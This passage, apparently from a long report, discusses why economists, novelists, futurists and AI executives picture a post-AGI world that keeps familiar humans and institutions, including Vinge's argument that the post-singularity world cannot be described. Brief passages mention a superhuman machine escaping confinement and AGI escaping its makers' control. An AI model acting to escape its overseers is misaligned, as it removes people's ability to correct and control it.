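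Some economists may also keep familiar assumptions to get published, so their articles can look more conservative than their own views. One economist who commented under Kulveit's essay said that reviewers dislike unusual set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

The table shows what four accounts keep, and whether their authors argue for keeping it.

| Account | Money | Wages | Firms | States |
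|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Prices, without argument | Yes, but with a ceiling; argues for this | Competitive markets, without argument | Yes, to share out income; no argument |
| Trammell and Patel | Yes, without argument | Perhaps, but a tiny share of income; argue for this | Yes, without argument | Yes; argue that democracy can survive |
| L Rudolf L | Yes; argues that trade needs prices | Gone for most people; argues for this | Yes, without argument | Yes, as today's most durable institutions |
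| Korinek | Yes; argues that resources stay scarce | Collapse after a threshold; argues for this | Yes, without argument | Yes, with new taxes; no argument that they last |

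## Ordinary humans as the main characters of the far future

Economists keep human owners and workers in models that reach into the next century, and novelists have imagined people like us much further into the future. In Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories, begun in 1942, a galactic empire has lasted 12,000 years, and the mayor of a remote planet smokes cigars and worries about the planet's neighbours. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), set more than 20,000 years from now, dukes and barons fight over a desert planet. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, describes both as stories about people and societies more or less like our own, with better technology.

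The idea of ordinary humans as the main characters of the far future fits *Foundation* better than *Dune*, where some people train as human computers and others run a breeding programme to produce a man with superhuman powers. Asimov did think about whether people would change. His hero, Hari Seldon, predicts history mathematically, which works only if people keep reacting to events as they always have. Seldon's plan goes wrong when a mutant appears who can control other people's emotions.

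### Keeping superhuman minds out of the story

If machines become far cleverer than people, it's hard to see why the mayor would still matter. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them away from the plot. Five are easy to find:

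- A ban. In *Dune*, people revolted against thinking machines about 10,000 years before the story begins, and their religion still forbids anyone to build one.
- A catastrophe. In Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), nuclear war destroys modern science. Monks preserve scraps of it for centuries, and later generations rebuild civilisation in time for another nuclear war.
- A law of nature. In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost zone of the galaxy. Much of the story takes place further in, on a planet where packs of doglike creatures fight medieval wars.
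- Distance. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people miss the Singularity because they are inside bubbles where time stands still. They come out to an empty Earth, where a detective investigates a murder.
- Benevolent machines in the background. In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation, artificial intelligences called Minds run nearly everything and let people enjoy themselves.

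Banks wrote in *A few notes on The Culture* that seven or eight humanoid species formed the Culture about 9,000 years ago. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's AI Minds as having almost infinite power, which leaves little for a human hero to do. Banks avoided this problem by setting many of his plots at the Culture's edges, where it meddles in other societies. He told Strange Horizons that the Culture was initially just a society willing to use people like Zakalwe, a mercenary, for its "dirty but justified work". So Banks apparently started with a job for a human character and developed the rest of the civilisation later.

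Banks still changed more about his imagined world than many writers do. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) criticizes fiction in which people with futuristic technology face political problems from the distant past, and praises Banks as an exception. For example, the Culture needs no criminal justice system because it can assign a drone to follow a serious offender around.

An author who uses one of these devices has at least noticed that the presence of ordinary humans in the far future needs explaining, but may use the device because the plot needs it, without believing that it would work. Asimov's early Foundation stories don't explain why their humans are ordinary, though decades later he revealed that a robot had been secretly guiding humanity.

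Vinge doubted several of them. He thought a ban would fail because automation gives such an advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a superhuman machine would eventually find a way out, just as you would if people who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house. And he thought built-in rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, if strict enough to work, would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. He took catastrophe more seriously, telling Reason that physical disasters, above all nuclear war, were the most likely thing to prevent the Singularity.

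A ban also has to last. If each century had a 1% chance that somebody would successfully defy the ban in *Dune*, the ban would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries (0.99^100). If the risk were 5% per century, its chance of surviving would be about 0.6%. A taboo might grow stronger with age, though, which would improve the odds.

### Why readers want people

In *Why imaginary worlds?*, Dubourg and Baumard (2022) proposed that people enjoy invented worlds because humans evolved to enjoy exploring unfamiliar places, which helped them find food, mates and places to live. They also think that fiction exaggerates things that hold our attention in real life, such as romance, cheating, status and political rivalry. A story can satisfy a reader's taste for exploration with a strange planet, but it needs characters who fall in love to offer romance.

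Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2023) tested the idea about exploration in *Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories*. They analysed 9,424 films and the film preferences of 3.5 million people, and ran an experiment with 230 more people. Invented worlds appealed more to people who like exploring, are open to new experiences, are young or male, or live in richer places. This supports the explanation for strange settings but doesn't show that audiences want human heroes.

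Human heroes are more puzzling in science fiction, because one might expect its readers to accept very strange characters. *The psychological origins of science fiction* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2024) suggests that the genre appeals to a desire for new abstract information, such as how an invented technology or civilisation works. The paper uses this to explain why science fiction appeared so late in literary history and why some people like it much more than others. *Openness to Experience* (Dubourg, Jach and colleagues, 2026) adds that openness, the trait linked to enjoying imaginary worlds, combines curiosity with a tolerance for ambiguity.

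Readers probably have limits on how strange a character they will accept, because they follow a story by working out what its characters want. *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?* (Dubourg and Baumard, 2022) lists this ability to read minds among the existing human skills that fiction depends on. A superintelligence with motives nobody could understand would give readers nothing to work out. *The Cognitive Foundations of Fictional Stories* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues) argues more generally that human preferences rule out most of the stories that authors could tell. But nobody has measured how much strangeness readers will accept, and Dubourg and Baumard list the best balance between novelty and similarity to the real world as an open question.

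Readers also want the characters' choices to matter. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the Minds, the superintelligent AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, to Aslan, C. S. Lewis's godlike lion. He argues that the Narnia story would have made more sense if the children had led the armies themselves, without a lion who makes them unnecessary.

Familiar motives seem to matter more to readers than whether a character has a human body. Readers sympathise with the rabbits in *Watership Down*, and Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* points out that machines are the protagonists of Banks's *Excession* (1996), with the humans in minor roles. These machines, called Minds, joke, scheme and keep secrets, so readers can follow them much as they would follow politicians.

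Popular fiction is weak evidence of what novelists expect. Suppose they wrote as many books about incomprehensible minds as about humans, and readers bought only the ones about humans. The bestseller lists would be full of human heroes even if the novelists had no bias toward the familiar.

### Human minds in computers

Non-fiction doesn't need a hero, so human protagonists are harder to explain there as a storytelling choice. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which most workers are "ems", short for emulations. An em is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, based on a microscopically detailed scan, that thinks and feels like the original. Hanson expected ems to be possible in about a century, before anyone worked out how to build equally capable AI from scratch.

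Ems can live in virtual worlds, run faster or slower than a human brain, and make copies of themselves. Scott Alexander describes some of the consequences in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer who needs a thousand programmers can hire one excellent programmer and copy her, so wages fall to the cost of running an em. A hospital could save a copy of an em surgeon after a good night's sleep, then start a new surgeon from that copy whenever the one at work gets tired.

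Retirement would also be strange, because an em could live on very little savings by running slowly. If running an em at full speed costs $100 a year, an em with $10 in savings and a 1% return earns enough interest, ten cents a year, to run at a thousandth of full speed. It could live this way indefinitely, but it would experience only about nine hours per calendar year.

Alexander thought the book was good at breaking unexamined assumptions. Hanson argues, for instance, that our descendants might be poorer and shorter-lived than we are, and less likely to travel far. The Winding Number's *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* (2020) found it unimaginative because the ems are "absurdly human-like" and their society isn't radically different from ours. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, also objected that Hanson tacitly treats ems as being just as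 human as anyone else. But Caplan wanted more of the familiar, concluding that about half the book should have been about biological humans.

Ems are like humans because they are copies of humans, and Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to design a very different mind. The resemblance therefore follows from his premises, at least at first. Alexander doubted it would last. He expected competition to eventually produce ems that had no sexual desire, thought only about work, and were "effectively inhuman".

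In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human habits are more useful than they look. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form alliances. He thought adapting these traits made more sense than removing them. A commenter answered that a company would need to improve only one em, because copies of that em could take over a whole industry, and that an em that did the same work with 10% less computing would be worth a fortune.

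Hanson may well be right that early ems would be recognisably human. But researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. Even if redesigning the human mind took them centuries of their own time, it might take only months for biological humans. Hanson gave no long-term assurances, and Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) called Hanson's book too conservative to tackle later eras, when more unusual minds may dominate.

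Some of what Hanson carries over into his imagined future is familiar mainly to him. Alexander notes that ems may make decisions using prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades. Hanson includes them because he expects competition to favour efficient institutions, but the choice also resembles the experiments in which people built new animals out of whichever ones came to mind first.

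*The Age of Em* moves familiar humans into computers, but Hanson explains why they are there and changes most of what surrounds them. His case that brain emulation would come before AGI is weaker, because by 2026 AI had advanced much further. A post-AGI world may therefore have no emulated humans, or may get them only after much stranger minds.

### Farm animals after AGI

In *The future will be weirder than that*, published in March 2026, Michael Dickens makes the opposite complaint about animal campaigners who expect AI to transform technology while farms, lobbies and regulators carry on as before. He thinks the only plausible futures are ones in which AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. He doesn't find it plausible that transformative AI will arrive and factory farming will persist.

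Dickens argues that if people could develop self-replicating space probes within 500 years, superhuman AI thinking 100 times faster could do it in roughly five. Anyone who could build such probes could easily grow meat more cheaply than farmers can raise animals. AGI would also be better than people at campaigning and policy, so he sees no reason to plan for a world that has superhuman scientists but still needs human campaigners.

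Some analysts assume that institutions will stay the same, on the grounds that nobody can predict how they will change. Dickens replies that assuming no change is still a prediction. He suggests assuming instead that the first superintelligence will govern the world according to a written constitution. He considers this unlikely too, but more likely than no change, and easy to analyse because one can study the constitution and ignore politics.

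A commenter called Hazo answered that if AI does what people want, people will still be around, and they may still want meat from animals. Many already find cultivated meat unnatural. This is a good objection to the claim that animal farming must end, but a weaker defense of factory farming. People who care about naturalness tend to want animals to live outdoors, without hormones or antibiotics. Factory farms survive largely because they are cheap, and AGI could remove that advantage. Hazo's argument therefore makes the survival of a few outdoor farms more plausible than the survival of factory farming.

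Another commenter, titotal, objected that Dickens assumes AI will deliver every technology anyone has proposed. Someone in 1965 might have been baffled by a future with powerful pocket computers but no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. A third, Hodz, thought AI might replace programmers but never be able to do investigative journalism or personal care. Dickens replied that programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research, so AI would soon acquire the skills it still lacked. That is plausible for journalism, but people may want a human carer however good the machines become.

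Campaigners may also have a practical reason to plan for a familiar world. JamesÖz, another commenter, suggested that if the future is very strange, little that they do now will affect it. Suppose a campaigner gives the strange future an 80% chance, but thinks her work would help ten times as many animals in the familiar one. Planning for the familiar future would then do 2.5 times as much expected good. Dickens mostly accepted this, but objected to plans that assume AI will revolutionise technology and leave regulation alone, because they fit neither future.

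### What would keep humans central?

Even if ordinary humans probably won't be central in the far future, an author who puts them there isn't necessarily biased. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will still be central in a thousand years, and 30 strange futures share the other 90% equally. Each strange future then has a 3% chance, so an author who wants to describe the most likely future should choose the human one. But if 100 authors did this, all 100 books would have humans at the center, when about ten would match the odds. Together the books would give a misleading picture, even though each author made a reasonable choice.

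An author might also have a specific reason to expect humans to stay central, such as that people build AI to serve them. For this to keep humans central, developers must make AI that reliably serves people, each generation of AI must pass that loyalty on to the next, and whoever controls the AI must care about other people. Vinge doubted that machines smarter than humans would be our tools, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. In the best future he could imagine, unaltered people would be treated kindly and might only appear to be in charge.

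That would be enough for a story in which humans live well. For them to make the important decisions, they would have to turn down better advice, or the AI would have to leave some choices to them on purpose.

Humans could also stay central because governments restrict enhancement. They would have to restrict superhuman machines too, or people would fall far behind the machines. Nearly every country would have to enforce the rules, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an enhancement, which could include an ordinary computer. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If only some people refused enhancement, unenhanced humans would still exist but would probably have little power.

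Finally, the author may be describing a goal, as the Future of Life Institute asked its contestants to do, instead of making a forecast. She should still explain why people would choose to stay as they are when they could become something else. Her goals may also conflict. Vinge argued that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape. If he was right, people can't live forever and also remain ordinary humans. Banks's characters commonly live for about 400 years, which avoids the problem by giving up immortality.

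## Silicon Valley and Western assumptions in visions of AI

Many imagined futures are full of humans, probably because every novelist is human. Other familiar things vary by place, so an author in San Francisco may carry different parts of the present into the future than an author in Lagos. A few American companies have produced many of the best-known visions of AGI, and critics suspect that these visions present the customs of Silicon Valley as everyone's future.

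### Visions that institutions share

Many of these critics use the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. It means a vision of a desirable future that institutions share and promote, and that guides technology and policy. Their first examples came from the American government, which promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, and the South Korean government, which made nuclear power part of national development. One engineer's dream of cheap electricity would not become an imaginary until leaders had repeated it in public and ministries had funded it for so long that people stopped noticing the country could choose something else.

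In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett extended the idea to AI companies through a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about 1,000 words in "The Intelligence Age", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about 10,000 in "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett found four moves in both:

- Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that human lifespans will double.
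- AGI is the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.
- The authors admit risks, but the risks don't change their conclusions.
- Their companies seem necessary to the future, yet neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different cultures would not have converged like this unless something about their position pushed them to. But both men run American AI companies, and they wrote for much the same readers within weeks of each other. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity, and has no similar company that behaved differently as a comparison.

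A larger study that included the same two essays found them less alike. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, listed 19 powerful AI executives and investors and coded 14 texts by seven of them. Sentences gained points for claims such as that technology drives progress or will bring a near-utopia, and lost points for contradicting such claims or proposing remedies other than technology. Ten of the texts combined utopian promises with the view that technology drives progress. Altman's essay scored strongly in favour of technology as the answer. Amodei's was also full of hope, but Pérez-Urbina classed it with texts that challenge the idea of inevitable progress and propose political or social remedies. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily the other way. He had the same job both times, so his position can't explain everything he wrote.

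*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts from opposing camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates faster technology in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants research that serves marginalised communities. The paper examines what future society looks like in each text, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change course.

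They concluded that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy. This is a loose determinism, since anyone who thinks a treaty could prevent a disaster believes people have a choice. Talk of inevitability is also not limited to California. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

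### What a few texts can show

One essay is enough to show that an assumption exists, and the assumption may matter in itself if the essay's author runs a leading AI company. A few essays are much weaker evidence of how common the assumption is. If Barkett had drawn two essays at random from everything AI executives have written and found a feature in both, that feature might still appear in only 22% of the essays, because two random draws would then both have it about 5% of the time. Barkett actually chose the two essays because they were prominent and similar in type.

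Executives write only part of what people read about AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, most forecasting appears on research blogs, forums and prediction markets, and influences both industry and government. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are still fairly few large-scale studies of how people discuss AI. One covered 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for health care.

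With those limits, the texts do provide some evidence for four of the assumptions that critics object to:

- Growth is progress. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and Amodei hopes that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per person within a decade. But Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Brazilian and Chinese policy also treats AI as a means of economic modernisation.
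- Private companies lead. Andreessen casts entrepreneurs as the people who build the future and regulators as obstacles. By Barkett's reading, the state appears in Amodei's essay mainly as a military and diplomatic instrument. Neither text shows that its author expects venture capital in particular to survive AGI.
- Individuals choose. Andreessen calls markets an individualistic way to get better results for everyone. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that AI developers similarly treat people as separate individuals whose values they can infer from behaviour.
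- The important stories are in English. In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL from *2001* and Hollywood in general. Experts in Seoul or Mumbai might have named other films.

### Why are the robots white?

Critics have gathered more varied evidence for a fifth assumption, that AI is white. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) collects examples from robots, voice assistants, stock images, films and television, using "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour. The popular robots Nao and Pepper are white, and Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, has a White face. Cave and Dihal also searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence", using a browser that hid their location and search history. Among the top results, both pictures of human hands showed White hands,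 and both pictures of humanoid robots showed white robots.

A machine can be white without representing a White person, as a fridge is. In one set of experiments that Cave and Dihal cite, researchers coloured pictures of the Nao robot to match White or Black skin and asked people what race it was. Between 53% and 70% chose the matching race, and only 7% to 20% answered that the question did not apply. So people readily give a robot a race if its colour resembles skin, but they may not do so if it is made of ordinary white plastic.

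Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why intelligent machines are portrayed as White. Designers in mostly White places may copy the people around them, much as students inventing aliens copied familiar animals. People may associate intelligence and power with being White. White robot servants may also appeal to White people who want a life of ease without meeting people of other races. Cave and Dihal consider the first explanation insufficient, but it fits a remark they quote from two robotics researchers that the vast majority of humanlike robots look either Caucasian or Asian, because many of these robots come from East Asia. The other two explanations are harder to test because together they cover both powerful and servile white machines.

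Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejected the whole approach, arguing that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. That describes the software but doesn't explain why illustrators give it a face, or which face they choose. A better objection is that some of the films are more mixed than Cave and Dihal suggest. Their example *Ex Machina* (2014) has three White robots and three who clearly aren't, and the Guatemalan-born actor Oscar Isaac plays the man who builds them.

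Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for closer attention to gender and to the many ways people write whiteness into AI. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* (2021) that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White-looking machines get all sorts of roles, while people of colour get a few stereotypes. By that standard, judging diversity means looking at which roles characters of each race get, as well as how many characters there are. In *Ex Machina*, for example, the heroine is a White robot, while the robot who looks Japanese silently serves the meals.

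### The TESCREAL dispute

Gebru and Torres, an AI ethicist and a philosopher, argue more broadly that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that prejudices such as racism and ableism remain widespread among the people pursuing it. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they link to this pursuit: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman AI or life in space, and the others are concerned with reasoning well, doing good effectively and protecting the long-term future. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, because they think people can develop safety procedures for such systems.

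The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. AI could transform medicine even if some of the first people to predict it held ugly views about who should have children. The history is more relevant when judging goals. If an author's ideal future contains only clever and healthy people, it is fair to ask what happened to everyone else.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, much as Republicans and Democrats agree on a great deal that would stand out to a medieval peasant. But Brennan denies that the seven movements grouped under “TESCREAL” form a single ideology. Some effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely while Andreessen wants to speed it up.

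The shared assumptions Brennan lists include that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. People who believe all this expect less of the present to continue than most economists do. If they have a bias toward the familiar, it probably affects who they expect to be in charge more than what they expect technology to do.

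### Who counts as a person, and who decides?

Brennan also complains that Torres praises Indigenous wisdom and closeness to nature without describing a society based on them. Particular works and practices show more clearly what might change.

*Afro Algorithms* (Pabst, 2021) introduces a short animated film set in 2220, on the eve of the inauguration of Aero, the first AI to lead the Earth. Pabst places the film in the Afrofuturist tradition, which imagines the future from Black perspectives. The story follows Aero as she discovers who she is beyond her programming, rather than treating her as a tool or a threat. Although an AI now makes the decisions, the world still has a single leader, an inauguration speech, a broadcast and crossing guards. An author can therefore reject Silicon Valley's assumptions and still carry much of the present into an imagined future.

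Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, changes who counts as a person. A scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, and the robot later goes to school with human children. His troubles are partly about being accepted. But Tezuka kept much of the familiar world, including the family and the classroom.

Some Indigenous traditions would change the imagined future more. Schmer-Galunder describes Aboriginal Australian songlines, stories in which ancestral spirits sing the world into existence. Under these traditions, particular people are still responsible for particular areas of land. If an AI company wanted to drain a wetland to build a data centre in a future like the one in Andreessen's manifesto, it would buy the land from the owner. In a future based on songlines, it would need the agreement of the people responsible for that place, who might not think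 the land was theirs to sell. If the society also counted animals and plants as persons, as Schmer-Galunder reports that Indigenous American traditions do, the company would have to consider its obligations to those living in the wetland.

Schmer-Galunder also points out that many societies think people become persons through their relationships. Ubuntu, an African philosophy, bases rights and duties on people's dependence on one another. If a society applied this idea to AI, a copy that had spent ten years looking after a family could have different standing from an identical copy that had started running that morning. Someone who thinks personhood depends only on what is inside a mind would have to treat the copies alike.

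These are brief sketches of large traditions, and people within each disagree. Schmer-Galunder admits that anthropologists have also forced other societies into outsiders' categories, often for colonial governments.

### Stories written by language models

Authors now get help from language models, many of them built by the companies whose visions worry the critics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* was drafted by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised by researchers. If models have cultural defaults, these could enter accounts of the future without anyone choosing them.

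For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot. In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city, finds her home town in decline and revives it by organising a community event. Norwegian stories often add forest spirits. In one story for Ghana, the protagonist teaches traditional dances to young people absorbed in their smartphones.

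These stories keep much of the past, but Rettberg and Wigers did not ask for stories about the future. Their values are also nearly the opposite of Andreessen's, since the heroine gives up her career and the threat is sometimes a property developer. A model trained largely on American text can evidently have defaults unlike those associated with Silicon Valley.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, measured how deep the differences between stories for different countries went. They had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, over 120,000 stories per model. They trained a classifier to recognise the nationality, then removed the words most closely tied to each country until the classifier could no longer recognise it. They had to remove only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text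 was more similar across countries than the original stories were.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mark, who returns extra change to a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice, and Biren, who does the same at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket. If the story were Indian in more than its names and details, Biren might drive an auto-rickshaw and turn back through Mumbai's traffic to return a passenger's bag. Some of the similarity may come from the request, since there is a limited number of ways to teach a child about honesty. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

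Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of this bias. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes a study in which 108 people from across India examined 540 AI-written stories and found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of them. The models could mostly give the relevant facts when asked directly, but did not reliably use them in stories. Stories requested in Indian languages contained fewer culturally specific details than the English ones.

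*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* found a similar pattern in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which mostly drew people who looked Caucasian. Asking for another ethnicity often changed the skin tone but not the surroundings. Newer language models still have strong defaults, at least for characters' gender. ScienceAlert reports that when researchers asked for stories about animals, 65% of GPT-5.1's characters were male, and only 4% of Claude's were female, the highest share of any model tested. People given the same prompts wrote more female characters.

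None of these studies asked a model to imagine life after AGI. If the pattern holds for such requests, a story about Kenya in 2045 might feature the same lawyer in her robot taxi, given a Kenyan name and moved to Nairobi. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) argue in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* that such stories could narrow what people think is possible, because a few companies' systems produce a growing share of them and people recall familiar possibilities more easily. They support this with case studies and earlier research on the imagination, but do not test it experimentally.

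### Do the builders' assumptions predict the future?

One reply to the critics is that a parochial vision may still be accurate, because American and Chinese companies build the leading AI systems. If Kenyan children do get Californian AI tutors, an author who expected this was well informed, however parochial the vision sounded. The critics' own theory supports this reply. Barkett cites research on how promises about a technology attract money and talent, which make the promises more likely to come true. If an imaginary shapes investment and policy, it should also be a fairly good guide to what people will build.

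The institutions that AI's makers prefer are a limited guide to how everyone will live after AGI. American and Chinese visions can't both come true everywhere. Amodei imagines an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good, while Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese policy as using AI for social stability and modernisation under central planning. Other countries will also pass their own laws and decide what to buy. And if AGI escapes its makers' control, as MIRI fears, knowing which institutions they prefer will be little help in predicting how people live.

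Even a correct forecast can be a poor goal. Suppose an author writes that in 2045 every child in Nairobi will have an AI tutor from an American company. If this is a forecast, a critic should look at prices, Kenyan law and local competitors. If these all support the forecast, the author isn't biased, even if the critic hates the idea. If it is a goal, the critic should ask whether Kenyan parents want it and whether the author considered alternatives, such as a tutor that Kenyan schools control.

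Barkett is mostly criticising goals. He writes that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean. He objects that the world's poor appear in both essays as people who will benefit, but had no part in deciding what the future should be like. (They might agree with much of it, since few people are against curing diseases.)

Preference and forecast are hard to separate in Amodei's "eternal 1991". He wants democracy to win, but he also argues that humanity was already heading that way, at least as "a statistical tendency". Evidence could count against that forecast. If his hopes led him to overestimate the tendency, that would be wishful thinking. It would also be a bias toward the familiar, since he already lives in a democracy.

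## The argument that the world after a singularity cannot be described

Amodei thought he could say which kind of government would win after AGI. Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could predict that far ahead. If Vinge was right, it would be unfair to blame an author for describing the world after superintelligence badly, because nobody could describe it well. But that wouldn't make familiar depictions any more accurate, because if people can know nothing about that world, they can't know that it has salaries.

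### A story that nobody could write

In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence. He never wrote the sequel about the first enhanced human, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account.

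The problem lies in writing the characters, because an author who wants to show convincingly how a genius thinks has to do the thinking herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, though he allowed for some cheating. An author can plant a useful tool in an early chapter, choose only puzzles that her hero can solve, or decide that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks can make a character think faster than the author, but they are less effective at making the character think more deeply.

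Vinge came to a much larger conclusion, that the whole world would pass beyond our understanding once greater-than-human intelligence existed. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations put it in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

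The claim that the world after a singularity cannot be described goes much further than Campbell's letter. An author who can't write a genius's dialogue may still be able to describe the town the genius built.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a different kind of mind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it wouldn't, and a strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond a fast human as a human is beyond a fast dog.

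Nobody could predict everything a fast mind would come up with, since nobody can do 19,000 years of thinking in a week. But people could follow its ideas if someone explained them slowly enough, much as students follow proofs they could never have found. This is why readers can make sense of the emulated workers in *The Age of Em*. A strongly superhuman mind, however, might have thoughts that no explanation could get across. The argument that nobody can describe the world after a singularity therefore depends on strong superhumanity, because weak superhumanity would only make the world hard to predict.

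Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. Much of ordinary life depends on people being unable to do these things. If two minds merged for an afternoon and made a promise, for example, it would be hard to say who had to keep it. Vinge thought even the ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because they assume separate minds that stay the same.

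This is already a partial description of the world after a singularity, and a rather informative one.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The argument has three steps:

1. To know what a smarter mind will do, you have to be at least as smart.
2. After a singularity, smarter minds will shape the world.
3. So nobody alive now can describe that world.

Yudkowsky described a version of this argument in a post for MIRI (2007). In this version, you would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, so the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". He reported this view without defending it, and distinguished it from the more modest claim that the future will be much weirder than most science fiction. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* argues that you can't always predict what a superintelligence would do, because you would have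 to be a superintelligence yourself.

The first step is right about exact actions, because anyone who knew all of Deep Blue's moves in advance could copy them and play just as well. There are exceptions in very simple games. Many people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't beat them at it.

The second step is plausible but may not cover everything. Discussing Vinge's ideas, the physicist Michael Nielsen compared humans with bacteria. We are far more intelligent than bacteria, yet they carry on much as before because we mostly don't want what they have. Superhuman minds might likewise leave some of human life alone.

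Even if both steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. It needs another premise, that if you can't predict what someone will do, you can't predict the result. Chess is a counterexample, because you can predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict their moves.

### Predicting the result without the moves

On LessWrong, "Vingean uncertainty" means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves while being fairly confident of the result. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win.

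Suppose you watch Deep Blue play a weak opponent and estimate the chance of each legal move before it moves. You always give a total of 10% to moves that look like blunders to you, and your estimates turn out to be accurate. In a game of 40 moves, Deep Blue will play about four apparent blunders.

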